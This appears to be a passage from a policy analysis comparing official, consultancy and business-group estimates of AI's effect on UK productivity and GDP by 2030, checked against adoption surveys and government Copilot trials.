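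The detailed analysis is in an annex to the OBR's *Forecasting productivity* (2025), a briefing paper published on the same day. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reported the OBR's finding that AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth within ten years, with most of the effect in the second half of that period. DSIT also expects most of the gain after 2030, but from a much higher level in 2030. If AI's contribution to annual growth rose steadily to 0.2 points in 2030 and then to 0.8 in 2035, productivity in 2035 would be about 3.4% higher than without AI, still below the 4.1% that DSIT's medium scenario reaches in 2030.

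The OBR's long-term baseline is more cautious than that upper figure. In its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* report, published in July 2026, the OBR assumes that growth in total factor productivity rises from 0.8% to 1.0% a year over the ten years after the medium-term forecast ends. It attributes this to a growing effect from AI and the fading impact of Brexit. If nothing else changed, AI would be adding at most 0.4 points by about 2040.

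The OBR's latest *Economic and fiscal outlook* (October 2026), published two days after Narayan's answer, keeps the 0.2 points and refers back to the 2025 analysis. The OBR did raise its productivity forecast slightly, but mainly because businesses were investing more than it had expected. The AI estimate is now a year old, and AI agents have improved a great deal since it was made, which is one reason to think it may be too low.

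### From 0.2 points to pounds

The OBR's figure is a yearly addition to growth, and DSIT's £117 billion is a level gain. Converting one into the other requires a path for the years before 2030. The simplest is a steady rise from nothing in 2025:

0.04 + 0.08 + 0.12 + 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.60%

On DSIT's baseline, that gives:

0.60% × £2,840 billion = £17 billion

The path is an assumption, so the table tries some others.

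| How AI's contribution builds up | Level gain in 2030 | Extra GVA in 2030 (£bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily, reaching 0.2 points in 2031 | 0.5% | 14 |
| Steadily, reaching 0.2 points in 2030 | 0.6% | 17 |
| At the pace of DSIT's medium adoption curve, reaching 0.2 points in 2030 | 0.7% | 21 |
| 0.2 points in every year from 2025 | 1.2% | 34 |
| DSIT's medium scenario | 4.1% | 117 |

The first row covers the possibility that "medium term" means 2031, since the October 2026 forecast runs a year further than the previous one. The fourth row is the most generous reading, but it contradicts the OBR's statement that the effect builds over time. A fair conversion is therefore £15 billion to £20 billion, about a sixth of DSIT's central estimate and about a third of the £55 billion in its slow scenario.

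In 2030, AI adds about 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth in DSIT's medium scenario and 0.3 in its slow scenario, compared with 0.2 in the OBR's forecast. Comparing a single year avoids having to guess how AI's effect on growth develops before then.

Part of the gap comes from investment. The OBR described AI as raising total factor productivity and expected a broadly flat contribution from capital deepening. Without extra investment, DSIT's medium result is about £78 billion, still roughly four times the OBR's. Also excluding firms that had adopted AI by 2024 lowers it to about £65 billion. The remaining difference must come from assumptions about how widely firms will use AI by 2030 and how much they will gain from it.

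The OBR intends its central forecast to be as likely to prove too high as too low, whereas DSIT gave its scenarios no probabilities. The OBR's estimate is therefore a better guide to what will probably happen by 2030, even if it turns out to be too low.

### AI's share of all productivity growth

A level gain of 4.1% over six years is about 0.7 percentage points a year. In its November 2025 forecast, the OBR expected productivity growth from all causes to rise from 0.7% in 2025 to 1.0% in 2030, averaging about 0.8% a year. The October 2026 forecast is similar, with growth of 0.7% in 2027 and 1.1% in 2031.

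In DSIT's medium scenario, AI therefore adds nearly as much to productivity growth as the OBR expects from all sources combined, including AI, investment and skills. If both were right, productivity without AI would grow by little more than 0.1% a year, more slowly than in the years after the financial crisis.

The other possibility is that total growth will be faster than the OBR expects. Replacing the OBR's allowance for AI with DSIT's medium gain would raise productivity growth to about 1.4% a year. This is not implausible, since productivity grew by 2.1% a year before the financial crisis. But growth would have to speed up almost immediately. The OBR has been wrong about such recoveries before, and its *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025) acknowledged that successive forecasts had been too optimistic.

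The Bank of England's forecast also leaves little room for a large gain from AI. The Bank raised its estimate of productivity growth in August 2025, but after adjusting for hours worked, it was still about 0.1 percentage points below the OBR's forecast from that spring, according to the IPPR think-tank paper *Navigating in the fog*. That implies growth of around 1.2% a year in the medium term. The forecast covers all productivity growth and doesn't isolate AI's effect, but if AI contributed 0.7 percentage points, everything else would contribute only about 0.5.

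### What the optimistic scenario is worth

The OBR published two alternatives to its central forecast in November 2025. In the lower one, productivity growth stays at 0.5% a year. In the higher one it reaches 1.5%, because AI gives a larger boost and more of the recent weakness proves temporary.

| Scenario | Productivity growth by 2030 | Current budget in 2029-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.5% | £6bn deficit |
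| Central | 1.0% | £22bn surplus |
| Higher | 1.5% | £59bn surplus |

In the higher scenario, GDP in 2030-31 is 2.6% above the central forecast, or about £74 billion on DSIT's baseline. Even if AI caused all of that improvement, adding the £15 billion to £20 billion for AI already in the central forecast would bring the total gain to £90 billion to £95 billion, below £117 billion.

In the same scenario, GDP in 2030-31 is about £94 billion higher and tax receipts are £44 billion higher, equal to 47% of the extra output. This makes Public First's assumption that public services would receive half of its £400 billion look less generous than it does next to the other figures in its own report.

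But the OBR simplified the calculation by spreading the extra income evenly across wages, profits and other categories. It puts the effective tax rate at around 40% on labour income and 17% on company profits, so an extra £10 billion would directly raise about £4 billion if paid as wages but only £1.7 billion if kept as profit. If AI lets firms produce more while paying less in wages, the Treasury could gain much less than the scenario suggests. The OBR also assumed that ministers would leave departmental budgets unchanged in cash terms, but if private sector pay rose by 2.6%, nurses and teachers would probably expect a similar rise.

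### How much of the Budget depends on AI

Even the OBR's modest estimate for AI matters because the government has little room for error. In October 2026, the OBR expected the government to meet its main target with £15 billion to spare, and put the chance of meeting it at 56%.

If AI's contribution to growth rises steadily to 0.2 percentage points in 2030, it averages 0.1 points a year over the four years to 2029. Under the OBR's November 2025 rule of thumb, lowering growth by 0.1 points every year would worsen the current budget by £8 billion in 2029-30. So if AI added nothing to growth, about half of the £15 billion margin would disappear.

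Under the same rule, DSIT's medium scenario would improve the current budget by roughly £50 billion in 2029-30, more than three times the margin. A Chancellor who spent that money in advance would have to find it elsewhere if firms adopted AI more slowly than the scenario assumes. The OBR therefore has good reason to demand stronger evidence than a department needs to announce an estimate.

AI could also make the target harder to meet before it raises productivity. The OBR noted that some commentators have suggested that heavy investment in AI is competing for finance and, along with inflation and large deficits, pushing up the interest rates governments pay. A one-percentage-point rise in UK rates would add about £16 billion a year to borrowing in the medium term, twice what the AI assumption is worth in 2029-30.

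### Does DSIT count some gains twice?

DSIT built its baseline from the OBR's forecast of March 2025, eight months before the OBR published its 0.2-point figure. The March forecast does not seem to have included a separate allowance for AI. The OBR later explained that it had assumed that growth in total factor productivity would return to halfway between its averages before and after the financial crisis. Its alternative scenarios in March depended on whether the recent weakness would last. The OBR did not include AI in its optimistic scenario until November.

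The March baseline may still include some growth from AI. Something would have to drive growth halfway back to its earlier average, and that average included the benefits of computers and the internet. The OBR may in effect have assumed that some new technology would play a similar role. Nobody can separate out AI's share, but the later estimate suggests it could plausibly be £15 billion to £20 billion in 2030.

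Removing an overlap of that size from the baseline lowers the £117 billion by less than £1 billion. Using the November 2025 forecast, in which the economy grows by 9.3% between 2024 and 2030 rather than 10.6%, gives a medium result of £116 billion.

Because the estimate overlaps with the official forecast, only about £100 billion of the £117 billion is additional to that forecast, or around £80 billion excluding firms that had adopted AI by 2024. The overlap has been certain since November 2025, because every forecast that includes the OBR's 0.2 points already contains part of the gain that ministers quote.

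## Two business estimates from 2026: BCG and the British Chambers of Commerce

The lowest estimate from BCG, a management consultancy, is a cumulative gain of £400 billion over ten years. Most of that gain comes after 2030. The estimate implies a gain of only about £24 billion in 2030, not far above the £15 billion to £20 billion in the official budget forecast.

*The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity Depends on Getting Adoption Right* (Ruparel, Rulf and colleagues, 2026) presented the estimates on 6 June for BCG's Centre for Growth, which Raoul Ruparel directs. The report draws on BCG's work with clients. Its main finding is that ready-made tools do much less for the economy than custom AI in firms that also redesign how they work. BCG sells advice on making these changes, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. The finding may still be right, and BCG published enough of its method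 for others to test it.

### How BCG built its three scenarios

BCG applied the OECD economists' formula to 19 sectors with its own inputs, and raised the multiplier for extra investment from 1.5 to about 1.75.

The exposure scores come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. It scored occupations by how much of their work generative AI could do or assist with, and sorted them into four tiers. BCG matched the scores to official data on who works in which British sector. Its weights therefore reflect British jobs, whereas Public First's 2023 method used American ones.

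Imagine a sector with 100 workers. Thirty are in the two most exposed tiers, with an average score of 0.6, which makes the sector's exposure 18%. BCG's default gain is 15%, and it expects adoption to rise by 68 percentage points in ten years:

15% × 18% × 68% × 1.75 = 3.2%

BCG assumes that custom tools can also help workers in the next tier down. If the firms in this sector switch to custom tools, adding twenty such workers with an average score of 0.45 raises exposure to 27%. If the tools also raise the gain per user to 25%, the sector's productivity gain is about 8%, two and a half times the earlier result.

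| Scenario | Where firms use custom AI | Extra productivity growth (percentage points a year) | Total over ten years (£bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Nowhere: all sectors use ready-made tools | 0.3 | 400 |
| Targeted | Six sectors, including finance, ICT, professional services and public administration | 0.7 | 900 |
| Wider | Twelve sectors, adding manufacturing, retail and others | 0.8 | 1,000 |

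Doubling the number of sectors with custom AI adds only £100 billion. Fewer people in the extra sectors do work exposed to AI, and where BCG had no strong evidence that custom tools work better, it assumed the same gain as for ready-made ones. Ruparel and colleagues conclude that the government should concentrate on the most exposed sectors, which follows from the model.

The two BCG documents differ on which tiers of workers the broad scenario covers. According to the method note, ready-made tools help only workers in the top two tiers, but Ruparel and colleagues wrote that the scenario covers the top three. If they are right, custom tools reach no additional workers, and the entire £500 billion to £600 billion advantage of "deep" adoption must come from larger gains per user.

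### Where the 15% comes from

BCG reviewed over 175 sources on AI's effect on productivity and kept 90 results, some from controlled experiments and others from its own client work. Where a sector had good evidence, BCG used the average of that sector's results. Everywhere else it used 15%, the average of 15 results for common office work such as scheduling, email and simple writing. Those 15 results range from 2.5% to 45.9%, so 15% is a rough guide at best.

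BCG's figure is half the 30% that the OECD economists applied to every exposed task, and BCG calls its estimates conservative. But some of its other choices were generous, such as using the top of the range when a source gave a range of gains. Its own case studies are also likely to overstate the average, since consultancies seldom write up projects that failed. Ruparel and colleagues describe the gains as "deliberately targeted outcomes", meaning what firms could achieve if they get adoption right.

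The 1.75 multiplier is harder to defend. BCG got it by dividing 1 by 57%, Acemoglu's figure for labour's share of the cost of AI-exposed tasks. Acemoglu had used that share to scale his gains down, but BCG used it only to scale the result up. If BCG had done both, the two steps would have cancelled out, and its totals would have been about £230 billion to £570 billion instead of £400 billion to £1 trillion.

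Newer AI, however, could make the gains larger than BCG estimated. BCG modelled only current capabilities and relied on results that firms had already achieved, many of them with older tools. Ruparel and colleagues acknowledge that their estimated gains for software look modest after the rapid advances since the start of 2026. They did not try to estimate how much larger the gains might now be.

### What BCG's curve implies for 2030

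BCG expects 8% of firms to use AI in 2026 and about 76% in 2036. Its forecast uses an S-curve fitted to the spread of the internet among British users, with a ceiling of just under 91% of firms. BCG chose the internet because it also spread mainly through software and changes in how businesses work, without much new physical infrastructure. In this forecast, adoption grows fastest around 2031 and 2032, just after 2030, the year that ministers quote.

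BCG did not publish a figure for 2030, but its curve makes one easy to calculate. Adoption reaches 29% that year, 21 percentage points above the 2026 level. Adding up the corresponding increases for all ten years from 2027 to 2036 gives 349 points, so 2030 accounts for 6.1% of the ten-year total:

6.1% × £400 billion = £24 billion

The same calculation gives the other entries in this table, none of which are BCG's own.

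| | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 11% | 29% | 56% | 76% | |
| Broad scenario (£bn) | 4 | 24 | 54 | 78 | 400 |
| Targeted scenario (£bn) | 9 | 55 | 123 | 176 | 900 |
| Wider scenario (£bn) | 10 | 61 | 136 | 195 | 1,000 |

Using BCG's growth rates and DSIT's baseline instead gives £27 billion to £74 billion in 2030. A fair range for the level gain is therefore £25 billion to £70 billion. Public First's £400 billion is most probably a level gain for 2030, which would make it about sixteen times the gain that BCG's £400 billion implies for that year.

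BCG's four-year totals happen to be close to DSIT's estimates for 2030 alone. In BCG's scenarios, the gains from 2027 to 2030 add up to £54 billion, £121 billion and £134 billion. DSIT's three scenarios give £55 billion, £117 billion and £141 billion for the single year 2030. BCG's figures for that year are about half as large as DSIT's, so the similar totals don't confirm the government's estimate.

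The difference arises because BCG expects a smaller gain from each firm that adopts AI, not because it expects slower adoption. DSIT's medium scenario has almost the same adoption rate in 2026, 7.8%, but only 19% in 2030, ten points below BCG's. Dividing the ten-year productivity gain by the adoption rate behind it gives an average gain per adopting firm of about 4% in BCG's broad scenario and 12% in its wider one, compared with about 21% in DSIT's medium scenario.

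The 8% starting point fits the custom tools better than the ready-made ones. It is the share of firms that told the Office for National Statistics they process data with machine learning. About 35% of firms in the same survey used some form of AI, and many presumably already have the writing assistants and chatbots in the broad scenario. Starting BCG's curve at 35% would bring the fastest growth forward to about 2027 and raise the broad scenario's gain in 2030 from £24 billion to £38 billion.

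BCG also warns that gains may come later than its curve implies, because firms need time to retrain staff and reorganise. A one-year delay would reduce the 2030 range to between £16 billion and £40 billion.

The accounting firm EY has since estimated that AI could add £50 billion by 2030, as Ingham (2026) reported in *EY lifts UK growth forecast to 1.6 per cent on AI investment*. If that is a level gain, it is close to BCG's targeted scenario. EY also attributed its higher growth forecast for 2026 to AI investment, but that is a different effect. Building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not using it later makes anyone more productive.

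### The British Chambers of Commerce and Anthropic's scenarios

In November 2026, the British Chambers of Commerce (BCC), which represents local business groups around the country, reportedly put AI's contribution much higher, at about 2% to over 10% of GDP by the end of 2031. That is roughly £58 billion to more than £290 billion on DSIT's baseline, extended by a year. The BCC used scenarios researched by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models.

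These are probably the scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute. It has modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for the United States from 2026 to 2030. In the modest one, GDP is 1.6% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise be, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). In the substantial one, it is 8% larger. Another year of growth at the same pace would bring these gains to about 2% and 11% in 2031, which matches the BCC's range. If this is where the range comes from, the BCC left out the extreme scenario, in which the gain would be far larger.

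Korinek and colleagues modelled AI as taking over a growing share of cognitive work, such as drafting, analysis and programming. In their model, this raises output but also unemployment, because some workers lose their jobs and take time to find work in other occupations. DSIT and BCG left unemployment out of their calculations.

The table combines the paper's results with details from Axios, Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) and Cambridge economist Diane Coyle's essay *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026).

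| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI by 2030 | Firms use it for 4% of all tasks | It can do half of knowledge work, but firms don't yet use it for all of that | It performs almost half of today's cognitive work |
| US GDP growth | 2.4% a year | 5.4% a year | 15.4% a year |
| Jobs | Unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points | Employment in cognitive jobs falls by 4% | Unemployment reaches 12%, and 18% among cognitive workers |

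The modest scenario has nearly the same gain per task as DSIT's medium scenario. In the modest scenario, AI raises GDP by 0.4% for each 1% of tasks it is used for. In DSIT's scenario, 19% of firms use AI in 2030 and roughly half of all tasks are exposed to it, so AI is used for about 9% of tasks and raises GDP by 4.1%. The two estimates differ mainly in how much work firms use AI for by 2030.

The substantial scenario would require a much sharper break with past experience, with AI adding more than three percentage points to annual growth by 2030. Coyle notes that the spread of broadband internet added about one point to American growth in the late 1990s. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed American adults, and the median answers were consistent with the substantial scenario. The survey is interesting as a record of expectations but is weak evidence about the economy.

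Applied directly to DSIT's 2030 baseline, gains of 1.6% and 8% would be worth £45 billion and £227 billion, and DSIT's whole range falls between those figures. Using American results for the UK is somewhat justified, since the OECD economists projected similar gains for the two countries. But these scenarios count payments for American AI models as American GDP, and those payments would be a cost to British firms.

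In June, the British Chambers of Commerce (BCC, 2026) forecast that the economy would grow by 0.9% in 2026, 1.0% in 2027 and 1.3% in 2028. A gain of 2% spread over the five years to the end of 2031 would add about 0.4 percentage points a year, which is ambitious but conceivable. A gain of 10% would add 1.9 points a year, more than the total growth the BCC forecast for any year from 2026 to 2028.

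#### Who gains and who loses work

The range of GDP figures doesn't show how much the scenarios differ in their effects on workers. In the substantial scenario, pay stalls for knowledge workers while everyone else gains, according to Fortune. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 45%, so GDP would have to be a third larger to keep the total paid to workers the same.

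A BCC headline figure of 10% of GDP would therefore not mean 10% more pay for its members' employees, or 10% more revenue for the Treasury, which taxes wages more heavily than profits. So far there is little sign of large job losses in small firms. The BCC's survey with the University of Essex, described in ISER's *Major jump in tech adoption*, found only a limited effect on headcount. That fits the modest scenario but does not rule out the substantial one, because the two differ little at this stage. Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic, told Axios that the speed of progress and adoption over the next year or two should show which path the economy is on.

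#### What the BCC and its partners want

The BCC has reasons to favour a large number. It wants the government to give small firms grants towards the cost of AI products and to reserve up to £1 billion from the Growth and Skills Levy, a charge on employers, for AI training. Many of the firms that would receive the money belong to local chambers. These measures are among nearly 20 proposals in a policy report described in Business Quarter's *British businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026). The accountancy and advisory firm BDO was the BCC's partner for the survey that accompanied the report.

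AI companies are also involved in the campaign. The British Chambers of Commerce's *BCC AI Adoption Superpower Book* (2026), an essay collection from November, includes chapters by the managing director of Google UK, a director at Microsoft and BCG's Ruparel, with a foreword by Narayan. The BCC says the contributors' views are their own. Anthropic sells the technology whose benefits its scenarios describe, as Google did when it commissioned Public First. None of this shows that a company influenced the modelling, and Anthropic's fastest-growth scenario also has mass unemployment, which is unlikely to help sell the technology.

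### A lower estimate tied to skills

The Learning and Work Institute, a research organisation that works on skills and employment, expects much less. *Building an AI-ready workforce* (2026), which the institute produced with the Rigby Foundation, puts the net gain from AI at up to £80 billion by 2035. In its central scenario, that is a productivity improvement of about 2.3%, according to Business Quarter's *AI skills gap threatens £80bn productivity prize* (2026).

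This is a level gain, but for a year much later than 2030. On BCG's adoption curve, about a third of the gain, or some £27 billion, would arrive by 2030, which is close to the figure in BCG's broad scenario. DSIT's slow scenario passes £80 billion well before 2035.

It is not entirely clear whether the £80 billion would come from AI itself or from investment in AI skills. The institute attributes it to AI on its report page, but a headline elsewhere on its website reads "AI skills investment could add £80 billion to the UK economy". Skills England made a similar leap from AI to skills when it described the whole £400 billion as a skills gap.

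### Will anyone want the extra output?

Coyle's essay, published on 3 December, criticises how economists study AI. She argues that almost all economic studies of AI look at supply, meaning how much more people could produce, and that few examine what the extra productivity will be for. In her view, growth comes from meeting human needs and wants, and a problem that technology has already solved stops being a source of growth.

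Coyle's examples are technologies that became indispensable and then shrank as a share of the economy. A monk took about two years to finish an illuminated manuscript, but within 50 years of Gutenberg's first press, printers were producing millions of books a year. Printing now accounts for 0.5% of UK GDP, though a scribe at the time might reasonably have expected it to keep driving growth. Electricity generation accounts for about 2%. If AI succeeds, Coyle expects its share to shrink too, because the work it does will become cheap and people will spend more of their money on other things, perhaps on human relationships and handmade goods.

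An industry can make up a small share of GDP and still bring large benefits. Printing takes up little of the economy because books are cheap, but readers still benefit from them. Coyle's history is therefore a better argument against expecting AI to drive growth for decades than against a gain of a few per cent by 2030. It is strongest against the extreme scenario, in which the economy doubles in about five years and customers would have to find uses for all that output almost as quickly.

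It also shows a weakness in the smaller estimates. BCG assumes that people spend the time AI saves on other productive work in the same job. But if an accountancy firm's staff can prepare a client's annual accounts in 15% less time, the client still needs only one set a year. The firm can offer tax advice, find more clients or cut its prices, but if nobody wants the additional work, it will eventually employ fewer accountants. National output then rises only when those people find other work that customers will pay for.

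BCG describes its results as the potential gain if firms adopt AI as fast as they adopted the internet and workers match the gains found in experiments. It says they are "not a GDP forecast". Its model leaves out new products and the movement of workers between sectors. Ruparel and colleagues say these omissions probably make the estimates conservative, since AI might create new kinds of demand. The estimates could also be too high, for the reason Coyle gives.

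Korinek and colleagues do model workers moving to other occupations, which addresses part of the problem. Coyle does not offer a number of her own. If only half of the time saved went into work that somebody wanted to buy, BCG's implied gain in 2030 would fall from between £24 billion and £61 billion to between £12 billion and £30 billion.

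## What UK data show so far

DSIT's medium scenario, which runs to 2030, implies that 7.8% of British firms use AI in 2026 and that AI has already made the economy about 1.7% more productive. Surveys can test the adoption figure, but the productivity figure is much harder to test.

### A third of firms use some AI

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the main survey of AI use by UK businesses. Its *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses*, published in July 2026, reports that about 35% of firms with ten or more employees were using AI in June, up from about 12% in September 2023. The share was 49% among firms with at least 250 employees and 28% among those with fewer than ten. It varied by industry, from 58% in information and communication to 13% in construction.

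The survey gives firms a list of technologies instead of asking a single question about whether they use AI, and the ONS counts any firm that reports at least one as a user. A builders' merchant that makes posters with a free image generator therefore counts the same as a retailer that sets all its prices with machine learning. Large language models were the most common technology in June, at 18% of firms with ten or more employees, followed by AI for creating visual content (16%), machine learning for processing data (12%) and machine learning for processing images (6%).

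The survey is voluntary, and 26.7% of firms replied. The ONS wrote that 38,637 businesses responded, but this is more likely the number it contacted, which would mean about 10,300 replies, still a large sample. A bigger weakness is that the survey leaves out several industries, including finance and insurance, which the OECD economists rank among the most exposed to AI.

Adoption is growing faster than DSIT assumed. Among firms of all sizes, 10% used AI in September 2023 and 20% in June 2025. *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (ONS, 2025) reported 23% for September 2025, and a later edition (ONS, 2026) reported 25% for December. By June 2026 the share must have been at least 28%, the rate among the smallest firms. That is growth of at least 40% in a year, compared with 25% a year in DSIT's medium scenario.

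Other official surveys give similar figures. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April. It found that 32% used AI, up from 16% a year earlier, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. The UK government's *UK business data survey 2026* found that 41% of firms that handle digitised data used AI. Those firms make up 86% of all businesses, so about 35% of all businesses use AI if the rest don't.

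Surveys of other groups give much higher figures. In a survey of senior executives that the ONS cites, 71% of UK firms used at least one AI technology. The ONS itself found that 55% of working people in Great Britain use AI for work or education. Some of them use it without their employer's knowledge, which business surveys tend to miss. Interviewers for the UK government's *AI Adoption Research Report*, the 2025 round of the telephone survey, asked to speak to the person responsible for technology, so they could not detect unofficial use.

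### Which definition matches the OECD's

Neither 35% nor 71% is comparable with DSIT's 7.8%, because Filippucci and colleagues counted only regular use of AI in a firm's core business. BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology* starts from a similarly narrow figure, the 8% of firms that processed data with machine learning in March 2026. The match with DSIT's 7.8% is partly a coincidence, because BCG's figure measures the use of one type of technology, which is little indication of how much a firm depends on AI. It would include a company that runs one sales forecast a month but not a law firm that drafts every contract with a language model. The ONS's figure for machine learning was 12% in June, though BCG's 8% may also include the smallest firms.

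In June the ONS began asking firms how extensively they use AI. Among AI-using firms with ten or more employees, only 10% answered "extensively", which is 3.5% of all firms of that size. This measure is the closest match to the OECD's definition so far, but it is rough because the question is new and large firms often did not know the answer.

The 2030 estimate depends heavily on which definition is used. The table takes each 2026 share, grows it by 25% a year, as in DSIT's medium scenario, and applies DSIT's gain per adopting firm. Only the DSIT row is an official result.

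| Definition of AI use | Share of firms in 2026 | Share in 2030 | Extra GVA in 2030 (£bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI technology (ONS, June) | 35% | 86% | 525 |
| Machine learning for data (ONS, June) | 12% | 29% | 180 |
| Machine learning for data (BCG, March) | 8% | 20% | 120 |
| DSIT's medium scenario | 7.8% | 19% | 117 |
| Extensive use (ONS, June) | 3.5% | 9% | 52 |

The result in the first row is above £400 billion only on the assumption that the builders' merchant with the posters gains as much as a firm that has reorganised its work around AI. Anyone who cites the 35% as evidence that the UK is far ahead of the government's scenario wrongly assumes the same thing. On the closest definition, the UK is behind that scenario, and the result for 2030 is just below the bottom of DSIT's range.

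Adoption data can't yet show which of DSIT's three scenarios the UK is following. In the slow scenario, 7.2% of firms use AI in 2026, compared with 8.2% in the rapid one. The survey data are too imprecise to detect this difference of one percentage point, because they don't establish whether the true figure is nearer 3.5% or 12%.

Firms are also adopting AI faster than they are deepening their use of it. Since September 2023, the share of firms using any AI has almost tripled, but the average number of AI technologies per firm using AI has risen only from 1.4 to 1.6. Close to 60% of firms using AI use it to improve existing operations, and far fewer use it to develop new products or enter new markets. Only 11% of firms with ten or more employees have trained more than half of their staff in AI.

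### The Copilot trials in government

The government's best-known test of AI on its own staff was a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. About 20,000 employees in 12 government organisations used it from the end of September to the end of December 2024. The Government Digital Service reported in June 2025 that participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day.

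That is nearly 6% of a working day of seven hours and 24 minutes. If every UK worker saved that much time and put it to equally productive use, output in 2030 would be about £175 billion higher on DSIT's baseline, a larger gain than in DSIT's rapid scenario.

But the 26 minutes is users' own estimate. Nobody timed their work, and the trial had no comparison group doing the same work without Copilot. People are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without a tool, particularly when they like the tool. Civil servants also spend much more of the day on documents and email than most workers do, so applying their savings to the whole workforce would give too high a figure even if their estimates were right.

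The Department for Business and Trade ran a more thorough evaluation over the same three months and published it in August 2025. It gave 70% of its 1,000 Copilot licences to volunteers and allocated the rest at random. Evaluators asked users to keep diaries and compared how people with and without Copilot performed certain tasks.

Users liked it, with 72% satisfied or very satisfied. The results by task were uneven:

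- Copilot users summarised reports faster and more accurately than non-users.
- They also wrote better emails, but saved very little time on them.
- They produced slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse.
- They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately, although users had reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis.

The Excel result gives reason to doubt the 26-minute figure, because people reported saving time on work where a comparison found a loss. The evaluators found no robust evidence that Copilot had raised the department's productivity. It may still have had an effect, because measuring productivity was not one of their main aims and they collected little data on it. The trial also tested the Copilot of late 2024, and the models behind such assistants have improved greatly since then.

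A randomised experiment with the same product gives firmer evidence that it saves time. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Microsoft, followed more than 7,000 office workers at 66 companies for six months. They gave Copilot to a random selection of the workers and used records of computer activity rather than people's own estimates. Those who used Copilot spent about two hours less on email each week, close to the civil servants' 26 minutes a day. The researchers could not detect any change in how many tasks people did or which ones. Some of the saved time went into working less outside normal hours, which benefits workers but isn't counted in GVA.

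### Why saved minutes may not become output

A Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), examined whether the time workers save with AI leads to higher pay. It surveyed 25,000 workers in occupations that AI affects heavily and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving an average of about 3% of their working time. The records showed no effect on earnings or hours, and the data were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than about 1%. Employers could have kept the gain as profit, but if workers had become much more valuable, some of that would normally show up in pay eventually.

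The larger problem is that AI speeds up only some of the steps in a job. If a council planning officer writes each report 30 minutes faster but the committee that decides on them still meets once a month, the council approves no more houses than before. To benefit from the time saved, it would need to hold more meetings or give the officer other work.

In parts of government, the time saved could not appear in GDP even if staff used all of it well. National accountants generally value central administration by what it costs to run, because a ministry's work has no market price. Measured output therefore stays the same if Copilot helps a department produce better policy with the same staff, and falls if the department produces the same policy with fewer staff.

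Private firms report a similar gap between effort saved and results. In DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, the 2025 telephone survey, most firms that used AI said it had made their staff more productive, but most also saw no change in revenue. A firm can save money without selling more, but sales would probably rise if staff were using the time saved to serve more customers.

The broadest evidence comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the UK, the United States, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. One reason may be how little people use it, as the executives themselves averaged 1.5 hours a week. If AI makes someone 30% more productive during those 1.5 hours, the gain that the OECD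 economists assumed, it saves 27 minutes a week, or about 1% of working time, whereas the civil servants reported saving almost 27 minutes a day.

The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, close to the gain of about 1.6% between 2026 and 2029 in DSIT's medium scenario. But they expect output to rise by only 0.8%, because they also plan to employ 0.7% fewer people. If they are right about their own firms, and the people they don't employ find no work elsewhere, the gain in GVA would be little more than half of what DSIT's method gives, because DSIT held hours constant.

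Few firms have cut jobs because of AI so far. Of the firms in the ONS survey that use AI to improve their operations, 6% had reduced headcount because of AI, 1% had increased it and 63% reported no change.

### Is productivity growing faster?

The Resolution Foundation, a think-tank, calculates that UK productivity has grown by 1.1% a year since late 2024, while the official estimate from the ONS is 0.2%, according to City AM's *Digital investment nearly doubles since 2019 yet AI’s growth contributions questioned*. The difference is mainly due to how they count workers. The ONS uses its labour force survey, which has had well-known problems, and the Resolution Foundation uses payroll records. If there were fewer workers than the survey suggests, output per worker was higher.

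DSIT's medium scenario implies that AI has added about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth since 2024. The Resolution Foundation's and the ONS's estimates of total growth differ by 0.9 points, three times that amount, so these figures could not reveal an AI effect of the size DSIT assumed. By the Resolution Foundation's estimate, AI could account for a quarter of recent growth. By the ONS's estimate, productivity would have fallen slightly without AI, which is possible but would make the recent record look even worse.

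Analysts at Morgan Stanley are more optimistic than either, putting private sector productivity growth at 1.8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Rob Wood and Elliott Jordan-Doak of the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics told clients there was "little evidence" that AI was making workers produce more per hour. They pointed out that firms using AI have not cut many jobs and that adoption has little relationship with vacancies. But a firm that produces more with the same staff has also raised its productivity, so the executives' own reports of no effect are better evidence for Pantheon's view.

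### Growth from building AI

The clearest signs of AI in the 2026 data come from industries that make or sell technology. The economy grew by 0.4% in the second quarter, and information and communication contributed almost half of that, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy's performance* (2026). Output in computer programming and consultancy rose by 3.7% in the quarter, after rising by 3.8% in the previous one. British makers of computers, electronics and optical products increased their output by 10.7% over the year.

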